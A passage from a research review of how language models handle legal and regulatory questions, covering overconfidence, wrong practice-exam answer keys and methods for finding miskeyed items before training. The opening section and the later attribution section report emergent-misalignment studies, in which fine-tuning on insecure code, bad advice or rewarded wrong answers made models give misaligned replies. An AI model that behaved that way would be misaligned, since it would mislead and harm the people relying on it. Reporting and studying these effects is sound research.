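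Misalignment can arise even without training on deliberately wrong text. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in several fields, including law. Misalignment appeared in many of these fields, even though the model received only a score and no wrong answers to copy. A developer who used exam keys to score a model's answers would likewise reward errors, but only on items where the key was wrong.

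In most of the fine-tuning runs, every example showed the assistant giving a wrong answer, which could teach a model what kind of assistant to be. A quiz page in pretraining is someone else's text among billions of other pages, so it should influence the assistant's character much less, though it could still teach the model a false deadline.

Later training on good data may also correct a model's behavior more fully than its knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned replies to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead cut the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Similarly, a chatbot that learned a wrong deadline from practice items might behave well after general training and still give the wrong deadline.

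None of these studies measured calibration. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that wrong answers shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with overconfidence, but this direction describes a trait of the model's replies and doesn't compare its confidence with its accuracy.

A study that measured calibration would need a control model fine-tuned on correct legal answers, because ordinary post-training alone can make a model far more overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual queries and found that the expected calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 1.7 to 26.4 points. Removing the chat format at test time wouldn't avoid the problem, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated with or without it.

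## How current models do on legal and regulatory questions

A model that gets a deadline wrong from memory may still get it right when given the text of the law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on EU law from memory, with the right documents, and with documents the researchers had altered. They ran the same tests in medicine for comparison.

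Their dataset, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 four-option questions about how one EU act legally affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote each question from a pair of linked documents in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. The documents date from 1953 to 2025. Most legal benchmarks take the applicable law as given, but here the model has to identify which rule is in force. For medicine, the team used MedQA, a set of exam questions for doctors.

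| Model | EU law: from memory | EU law: right documents | EU law: altered documents | Medicine: from memory | Medicine: helpful passage | Medicine: altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
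| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

When answering from memory, every model scored 14 to 27 points lower in law than in medicine. Giving the models the right legal documents closed the gap for most of them, while giving them medical passages added at most three points. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the legal questions were based on those documents and the instructions for writing them required that nobody could answer them without the documents, while the medical passages were only machine-written background.

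The altered documents pointed to a wrong answer without stating it, for example by changing the date on which an act took effect. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text, yet six of the seven scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Molfetta and colleagues call this measure "Knowledge Confidence", but it is accuracy with misleading sources, and they did not measure how sure the models were. A lawyer who didn't already know when an act took effect would also trust the document, so the errors are more worrying when the model knew the answer. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory but only 13.4% with the altered documents, so it must have abandoned many right answers.

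The paper's results don't fully support two of its conclusions. The first is that altered sources do more harm in law than in medicine. This is clearly true of the two GPT-OSS models, but the four smallest models did worse in medicine than in law. The second is that larger models resist altered sources less, but the larger Qwen3 model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models did almost equally well.

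The team also gave two models the answer options for MMLU's law questions without the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right option 65% of the time, and GPT-OSS 120B did so 60% of the time. The options may contain clues, or the models may have seen these widely copied questions in training. Either way, a high score on a published law test can overstate what a model knows about law.

### Law exams and statutes

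*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, both at about 52%, compared with 6% for guessing.

These scores are lower than the share of rules the models know, because a model can know most of the rules in a question and still get it wrong. A typical question gives several statements, and each option names a set of them that might be correct. With five statements there are 32 possible sets. On 385 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% when the researchers offered four sets and 36% when they offered all 32, although the law was the same. If it judged each statement independently, 36% would mean it judged roughly 81% of the statements correctly, since 0.81 to the fifth power is about 0.35.

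Models did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and worse in German than in English. The German and English questions come from different exams, so the results can't separate the effect of language from that of the law. On open questions, GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100, the highest of 35 models. Researchers who read the models' answers found flawed reasoning and references to wrong or invented authorities.

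*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 8,385 questions about Chinese law. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 64%, compared with 88% for six legal professionals. The gap was widest in applying the law, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 46% and the professionals 89%. These models are now old, as are those in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), a Vietnamese study that is more useful for the types of error it describes than for its scores.

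Le gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 the text of 60 articles from Vietnam's penal, civil and land laws. Each model twice explained every article in simple terms and invented an example. Law students then rated the 480 explanations for accuracy and sorted the errors into nine types. The most common errors were misread legal terms and examples that reached the wrong legal conclusion.

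Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating (4.71 out of 5) but had 196 errors in 120 explanations, while Grok-1 was rated 4.39 and had 89 errors. Claude 3 Opus could rate higher despite having more errors partly because the example counted for only a tenth of the accuracy rating, even though Le found that models struggled most with examples.

None of these four studies measured calibration. Those that tested 2026 models on law mostly used mid-range or cheap versions, so the strongest models may do better.

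### When the right answer is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models would reject every listed answer when none was right. The test builds on CaseHOLD, an older dataset drawn from American court opinions. Judges often cite an earlier case and add a short statement of what it decided, called its holding. Each CaseHOLD question removes that statement, and the model must choose the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

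Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The rate was 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the right holding was present, all six chose "none" in fewer than 8% of questions, so they strongly favoured choosing a holding. Demir ran them on their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might change the rates.

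The same test covered "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one, but it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had a correct holding.

Demir also measured calibration in Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on a law firm's own computer. Before any legal training, it answered 43.6% of questions correctly and its ECE was 50 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%. After fine-tuning on 10,000 correctly labelled questions of the same kind, its accuracy was 74.9% and its ECE was 2.3 points. Fine-tuning can therefore correct severe overconfidence on a legal task, at least for questions that resemble the training items.

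Courts were already penalising people for citing invented authorities when *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) appeared. *Large Legal Fictions* found, in Demir's summary, that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. Since then, legal publishers have released research tools that search case law, and general models have become much better at exams, but invented citations have not steadily declined. According to research that Demir cites, GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them from that year. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error much like giving Article 33's deadline as Article 34's.

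### How sure the models are

For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) wrote 60 short cases on Indian contract law, based on real judgments but without names. In early 2026, they asked three chatbots to give a verdict on each case and rate their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 10. Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 act that made it much harder for courts to refuse specific performance, an order to carry out a contract.

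| Chatbot | Right, all 60 cases | Right, ten cases on the 2018 changes | Average confidence | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 5 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 |

If a confidence score of 9.4 means 94%, ChatGPT was overconfident by about six percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23. Meta AI's scores did not help identify its errors, because every verdict it got wrong had a confidence score of 9 or 10.

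One of Perplexity's errors closely resembles the invented GDPR item. The amended law requires a buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else to do the work and charging the seller for it. Perplexity gave a seven-day period that doesn't exist. Meta AI relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling about whether the changes apply to older contracts. The court had recalled that ruling in 2024, but Meta AI presented the matter as settled and gave its confidence as 10.

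The three chatbots' verdicts were right 60% of the time on the 2018 changes and 81% of the time on the other cases. John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments under the old law outweigh the newer rule in the training text, but they accept that they can't prove this. Accuracy fell or stayed level from each group of ten cases to the next, so the last group may instead have been the hardest. The prompt may also have inflated confidence by telling the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict.

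Current models can state their confidence quite accurately on other subjects. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and found ECEs of 2.9 and 4.8 points. Both models had seemed less accurate and more overconfident until the researchers checked every apparent error and corrected the faulty reference answers.

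That finding may not hold for legal questions, because, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

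The direct evidence on regulatory calibration consists of 60 Indian cases and one American dataset. It shows that some widely used systems are badly overconfident about law, but it is too limited to establish how large the problem is in general or how the newest models compare.

### Overconfidence from later training

The best-documented cause of overconfidence is post-training, which is not specific to law. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 6 points for the base models and 19 for the post-trained ones, rising to 22 when the chat format was added. The increase varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 5.7 to 10.9 points and Gemma 3 4B from 6.2 to 42.1, although both became more accurate.

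The base and finished versions of a model share the same pretraining text, including any wrong practice material in it, so this material alone can't explain the difference between them. But the comparison doesn't show that the material is harmless, because a few confident errors about narrow rules would hardly change an average over all of MMLU.

Finished models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. The researchers asked models separately for their confidence in each of a question's four options. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. It was between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers that appeared as its own. A user can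 get a less inflated estimate by presenting the chatbot's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. This lowers the model's confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

### What each cause would look like

Later training is only one of several possible causes, and each should leave a different pattern of errors.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | What should make a difference |
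|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining | Too much confidence in every subject, with no pull towards a particular wrong answer | Testing the base model instead |
| Few texts about the rule | Scattered wrong answers on obscure rules, which vary between attempts | Asking about a well-known rule of the same kind |
| Superseded law | The old rule, given as if it were still in force | Asking about a date before the change, which makes the old rule correct |
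| Mixed jurisdictions | Another country's rule | Naming the country in the question |
| Wrong practice material | The wrong option that practice sites mark as correct, even if no old or foreign law supports it | Asking the question in words unlike an exam item |

The results so far fit several rows of the table. Meta AI's reliance on a recalled ruling looks like superseded law, but Perplexity's seven-day period does not, because John and colleagues describe it as invented. Models' lower scores on Swiss law and on the Korean bar exam could come from a shortage of text or from confusion with other countries' rules. Scores alone can't distinguish these two causes, so a researcher would have to check whether the wrong answers would be right in another country, such as Germany.

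The causes can also combine. An outdated practice site may still mark an old rule as correct, so a model that gives that rule could have learned it from the site, the repealed statute or both. The cause in the last row can be clearly distinguished from the others only when the practice error has no basis in any law.

### Matching models' errors to practice sites

A more direct test would use questions whose published practice keys are known to be wrong. If models learned from those keys, they should choose the wrongly keyed option more often than other, equally tempting wrong options. They should also be most confident when they choose it.

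A test of whether a model learned wrong answers from practice sites must account for how tempting those answers are. Suppose a researcher finds 200 four-option questions for which the sites give a wrong answer, and a model gets 60 of them wrong, choosing the sites' answer 36 times. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would match the sites about 20 times, and 36 matches would almost never happen by chance. But the sites' authors tend to make mistakes that other people also find easy to make. If candidates who have never seen the sites choose the same wrong answer in half of their errors, the model should match about 30 times without having learned anything from the sites. Chance would then produce 36 or more matches about 8% of the time, so the result would be only weak evidence that the model learned from them.

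In one question, Demir replaced the true holding with one from another case, and all six ordinary language models chose the replacement. Demir created this pairing for the experiment, so no practice site could have marked it as correct. The models must have chosen it because of its wording alone. Agreement between models on a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that they learned it from the same page.

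The same applies to repeated answers from one model. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them it gave the same wrong answer on all three further attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight errors. This rules out random guessing as the cause of those errors, but a tempting misconception could still explain them.

Researchers could control for how tempting each wrong option is by using exam boards' records of how often candidates choose it. Simple slips in an answer key are especially useful because an editor who types B instead of C may mark an option that nobody finds attractive, but slips are less likely than misconceptions to appear on many sites. Researchers could also check publication dates, since a key that first appeared after a model's training data ended can't have influenced it. If models match these later keys just as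 often as earlier ones, the sites are not the cause.

The test should use token probabilities where they are available. A strong model may get too few of the 200 questions wrong to allow a comparison, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives the wrong options on all 200. Where possible, they should also test the base model, because later training inflates a model's confidence in all its answers. They could then check whether the probability of the wrong option rises with the number of sites that repeat it, as expected from the frequency argument.

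A medical study already uses part of this design. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests four open models on Spain's exam for trainee doctors. It measures calibration separately for old exams, which have been online for years, and for the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after the models' release. A difference in calibration could come from exposure to the old exams, but it could also come from one year's exam being harder than another's. The study also includes a physician's comments on 123 questions, 15 of which the physician answered differently from the official key. A matching test could start with those 15 and measure whose answer the models give and how confident they are.

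None of the legal tests above compares models' wrong answers with the answer keys on practice sites. There was also no control for tempting options in the earlier hint that models had memorised MMLU's faulty law answer keys, so the models may have chosen those answers simply because they looked right. It remains unproved that wrong practice material causes overconfidence about law, although later training has been proven to cause overconfidence in general.

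### Looking up the law

A chatbot with search can read Article 34 before it answers, which should correct a wrong deadline whatever its cause. In the EU law results, having the right documents raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 70.5% to 97.5%.

That test handed each model the right documents, whereas a real search has to find them. The figures give a rough idea of how reliable it must be. Let $f$ be the share of searches that return the right text, and suppose that all the others return something as misleading as the altered documents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, search beats memory only if

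$$0.975f + 0.140(1-f) > 0.705, \quad \text{that is, when } f > 0.68.$$

The threshold for GPT-OSS 120B is about 0.62. These are worst cases, because a failed search usually returns something irrelevant rather than a carefully altered statute. But a page of practice questions with a confident but wrong explanation misleads in much the same way, and a search for a question worded like an exam item could well return one.

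Systems in use still make many errors. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In the Indian test, Perplexity searched the web for each answer and still got 14 of 60 cases wrong, usually with high confidence. It did worse than ChatGPT, though the two systems differ in much more than search.

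Small models may not benefit from retrieved legal text. When Liu and colleagues gave it to four Qwen models, the two older models got worse, one falling from 49% to 35%. The two newer ones seemed to improve, the larger from 28% to 46%. But that larger model had scored 56% without retrieval in the study's main test, so the 28% may reflect a problem with the set-up rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

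Models can make mistakes even when given the right text, as they did in the Vietnamese study when the prompt included the article itself. One way to reduce these mistakes is to have a program apply the rule. *Law And Order* (2026) used seven models to turn American tax instructions into a program, ran it on tax returns for 2025, and used the results to repair faulty parts. The system scored 100% on all four measures with the best model and 0% on two of them with the weakest. This method suits tax returns because the answer is a calculation. A program could apply a 72-hour limit just as reliably, but it couldn't decide whether a breach is likely to result in a high risk.

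## Finding wrong material before a model is trained on it

A chatbot that looks up the law can avoid repeating a wrong deadline, but developers could also try to find the wrong item before training and remove it. They can compare many models' answers to the item, ask one strong model to check the answer key, compare the key with the law, or trace a model's wrong answers back to the training examples that caused them. Except for the comparison with the law, these methods work much better on one author's mistake than on a mistake that many authors share.

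### Language models as test-takers

Online practice items come without the candidates' answers that exam boards use to find wrong keys, but language models can supply answers instead.

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this idea in *β³-IRT*. They treated 12 classifiers, simple programs that sort data into categories, as the test-takers. The items included images of handwritten digits, and the researchers gave 20% of the test images wrong labels. Their item response model allows an item to have negative discrimination, meaning that abler test-takers do worse on it. Most items with negative discrimination had wrong labels. The method worked poorly when the classifiers' training data also contained many wrong labels, because these distorted the estimates of ability. Language models that have learned from wrong practice material could cause the same problem.

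Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the idea to 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used the four-parameter form of item response theory (IRT), in which the probability that model *m* chooses the key of item *i* is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\bigl(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The floor, $c_i$, is the chance that a very weak model chooses the key, which is about 25% if it guesses among four options. The ceiling, $d_i$, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model chooses it. The ceiling should be near 1 for a sound item and low for a miskeyed one, where strong models choose a different option.

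Ranking items by their estimated ceilings doesn't work well, because about two-thirds of the estimates are almost exactly 0 or 1. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 0 and once with it forced to 1, and compare the results:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

The log-likelihood averaged over the models, $\ell_i$, measures how well a curve predicts the models' answers. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is positive, a curve that falls with ability fits better than one that rises, and the item goes on a list for review.

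Suppose 50 weak and 50 strong models answer the invented GDPR item, whose key is "within 72 hours". Twenty of the weak models and five of the strong ones choose the key. With a ceiling of 0, the curve can fall from 40% to 10%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.499. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is a flat line at 25%, and the average is −0.562. The difference is +0.063, so the item goes on the list.

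Suppose that most models have learned the 72-hour mistake, and that 30 of the weak models and 45 of the strong ones choose the keyed answer. The difference becomes −0.063 and the item looks sound. If an editor then corrected the key to "without undue delay", and all the remaining models chose that answer, the score would be +0.063 and the test would flag the correct key.

### How good the statistics are

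Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten most capable models gave a different answer from the key, reached 91.5%. Developers could get most of the benefit without fitting curves. The forced-ceiling test also worked with fewer models. Precision among the 100 highest-scoring items was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

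The 95% figure leaves out items with no single best answer. Land and Bikel's test gave a positive score to 874 items, and 81% of these were either miskeyed or "subjective". Law questions often have several defensible answers, so a review list for law would probably contain many subjective items. The benchmarks also differ greatly from licensing exams. Only 32 of the 874 items came from the three factual multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover mathematics and science. Most of the others asked which of several chatbot replies was best.

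Land and Bikel could not have people review all 20,986 items, so they had GPT-5.4 label which answer keys were wrong, using arguments from strong models on both sides. They checked the highest-scoring items by hand, except for expert-written science questions, and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes marked a key as correct when the item had no single best answer. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 test-takers hardly changed the ranking. But a mistake shared by all the strong models would affect both the scores and the labels used to evaluate them.

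An error shared by every model might not get a score. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, because such items provide no information about ability. The shared answer differed from the key on 27 of these items, and Land and Bikel judged 22 of those keys wrong. The shared answer matched the key on the rest, so an item whose key repeated a misconception shared by every model would be in this group, and nobody would review it.

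Strong models can also disagree with an answer key that is correct. On a difficult item, weak models may guess while strong ones converge on a plausible wrong option. This appears to explain six flagged items in the science benchmark GPQA, where Land and Bikel assumed the keys were right.

Human experts provide a more independent test. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, ranked items by how weakly success on each one correlated with success on the others, then had experts review the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% were faulty, though the faults included ambiguous wording and software that marked right answers as wrong. One benchmark includes questions from a Thai exam for investment professionals. Its reviewer found a grammar question in which scanning software had misread a Thai seven as the similar-looking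 three, which removed the right answer. The same error could change legal deadlines in scanned exam papers.

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even that many models aren't equivalent to 60 independent candidates, because they learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this problem by how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If errors were random, this would happen a third of the time on a four-option item. A much higher rate on regulatory items would be a reason to distrust agreement between models.

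A model's preference for certain letters can also distort the statistics. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models and found that items with similar response patterns often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or A. This happened more when researchers scored the option letter rather than its text. Shuffling the options should reduce the problem. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead includes position preferences in a statistical model that covers every option, not just right and wrong answers. On the GDPR item, such a statistical model could show that strong language models avoid "72 hours" and prefer "without undue delay".

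### One model as the checker

A developer can also give an item and its key to a language model and ask whether the key is right. Gema and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the 5,700 MMLU questions that their experts had reviewed. They asked four models to classify each question as "ok" or "not ok". Claude 3 Opus did best:

| What Claude 3 Opus received | Faulty questions found | F2 score |
|---|---|---|
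| A simple instruction | 27.1% | 27.7 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 44.9% | 38.2 |
| Examples of faults, plus step-by-step reasoning | 48.9% | 40.3 |
| Five Wikipedia passages | 82.6% | 41.9 |
| Five passages from a web search dataset | 83.9% | 41.3 |

The F2 score combines recall, the share of faulty questions found, with precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty, and gives more weight to recall. Retrieved passages nearly doubled recall but hardly raised F2, so Claude 3 Opus must have flagged many sound questions. The published averages imply a precision of roughly 14% to 17% with Wikipedia passages. More than 9% of the questions were faulty, so flagging questions at random would have given a precision above 9%. The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model for the task, but they name Claude 3 Opus with retrieval as the most accurate method.

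These scores are out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2024. More recent results are much better, but they measure something slightly different. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 100 school mathematics questions to review, along with the answer key and examples of other models' answers, and report 98% precision. In about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions, the fault was that the grading software had rejected right answers because of their format. Only about one had a wrong key. The result is therefore evidence that o1 could recognise "$7.00" and "7" as the same answer, but almost no evidence about whether it could find wrong keys.

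*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used several models to check the answer keys of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. The researchers reviewed every question on which at most one model's answer matched the key and confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they reviewed were difficult, needed a picture or referred to another question. A short manual review was enough to separate the wrong keys from the hard questions, but the researchers did not check keys that two or more models agreed with.

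None of these studies measured how many wrong answer keys to legal questions a current model can find. A strong model would probably recognise the mistake in the GDPR item, because Article 34 is well known. It would be poor at checking the key for an obscure notification rule that it had learned only from wrong practice material. The explanation printed with the item could also lead it to accept a wrong key. A sensible precaution is to have the model answer the question before it is given the key or the explanation, and then compare its answer with the key.

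### Comparing the key with the law

A checker can test each exam item against the law instead of relying on what models or candidates believe. It first has to work out which country and date the item refers to. It then finds the provision in force there on that date and compares it with the item's answer key and explanation.

The comparison is easier for some rules than others. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which deals with commercial contracts, explains that a checker can compare a number directly with its source, but an obligation with exceptions is right only if every part matches. The invented key gives a number of hours and Article 34 gives none, so even a simple program could find the conflict. The item about the stolen laptop is harder to check because Article 34's exceptions make the answer depend on facts that the item leaves out.

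In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested how much it helps models to have the right version of the law. Their 312 questions concern German statutes that changed, and each describes events on a date that determines which version applies. They compared models answering from memory, with web search, and with provisions selected, in one of two ways, from the versions in force on that date. The table gives the share of answers that reached the right legal conclusion on questions about a single provision.

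| Model | Version needed | From memory | Web search | Law in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | New law | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New law | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Old law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old law | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old law | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of the questions. Web search was less reliable, partly because it tended to return current law even when the question concerned an older version.

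The experiment only tested the system on answering questions, but the same system could check answer keys by flagging any item whose key differs from its own answer. It would flag many correct keys if it reached the wrong conclusion as often as these models did. However, the error rate should be lower for ordinary practice items, because the experiment's questions all concerned amended provisions.

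The right text can also be hard to get. Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable archive of past statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website. A model given official text can still write flawed questions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from the statutes, but legal experts accepted only 312. Some of the rejected questions had answers with legal errors, while others were about changes that were only editorial or did not affect the outcome.

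Many legal databases also record which documents are out of date, but a checker that relies on such a record will miss any changes it omits. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which replace one another much as regulations do. They asked four models to review answers, some of which cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. They gave the models the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards and, in some tests, a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from that record, so it wrongly listed some standards as in force.

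| Model | Outdated citations caught without the record | Caught when the record said "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup program would have done the same. The models were most useful where the record had gaps, yet there they caught fewer outdated citations with the record than without it. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

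That last error matters in law because legislatures usually amend an act instead of replacing it, and the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR in this way. Shah and colleagues tested only the replacement of whole documents, so their results don't show whether a model could tell which provisions an amendment had changed. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the checker the full text of the current provision, where an up-to-date version exists.

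### Tracing a wrong answer to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect from a model that developers have already trained. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write the influence of example *m* on a behaviour $\phi$ as

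$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight that training gives to example $z_m$, and $\theta^*$ is the trained model's parameters. The last gradient shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that example. The first shows how the same changes would affect the behaviour, such as the tendency to answer "72 hours". $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained model. It is too big to compute exactly for a large model, so Paulo and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. They also tried leaving $H$ out and measuring how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, which worked almost as well.

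They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, taken from the OpenAI study of emergent misalignment. About 45% of its replies to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The researchers removed different parts of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each selection:

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
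| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The choice of examples mattered even more when the researchers kept only a small part of the data. After training on one selection of 5% of the data, up to 60% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with only 20% for another selection of the same size. All the examples were bad advice, so a harmful example can still have little effect on the model.

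Another of their experiments is more relevant to finding wrong answers. They trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice and compared how well EK-FAC, an attribution method, and WildGuard, a program that detects harmful content, could tell the two apart. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.9998, where 1 means perfect separation, and EK-FAC had 0.917. Attribution measures how much an example affects a behaviour, which is only a rough guide to whether the example is wrong.

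Paulo and colleagues studied misaligned behaviour rather than factual mistakes, so *DATE-LM* (2025) is closer to the problem of wrong answer keys. In that study, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on planted false facts sharply increased its false answers, and the benchmark tests whether attribution can find those facts in the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ordinary keyword search does this kind of tracing better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. To trace the GDPR mistake, a developer could start by searching for pages that mention both "72 hours" and telling customers.

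Attribution is poorly suited to screening data before training because it needs a trained model. A developer could train a small model first and use its scores to clean the data for a larger one, but the most influential examples differ between models. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, scores from other models were less effective at changing OLMo's behaviour than OLMo's own. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting language models' training examples.

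Self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, is a form of attribution that doesn't require anyone to notice a wrong answer first. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested it on image classifiers after mislabelling 10% of their training data. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because it differs from the other images with the same label, which makes it difficult to fit. But a mistake repeated on hundreds of practice pages could have low self-influence, because the other copies make each one easy to predict.

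Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021, also looks for surprising labels. It trains models on different parts of the data so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. It flags an example if the model gives a label other than the printed one a probability that is unusually high compared with the model's typical confidence in that label. This works for fixed categories, such as the department that should handle a customer's message, but it works less well for exam items, because option B means something different in every item. A developer could instead check whether the model gives the text of the keyed option a low probability. But if the 72-hour mistake appears in every part of the data, every model will have learned it and none of the copies will look surprising.

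### Scoring whole websites

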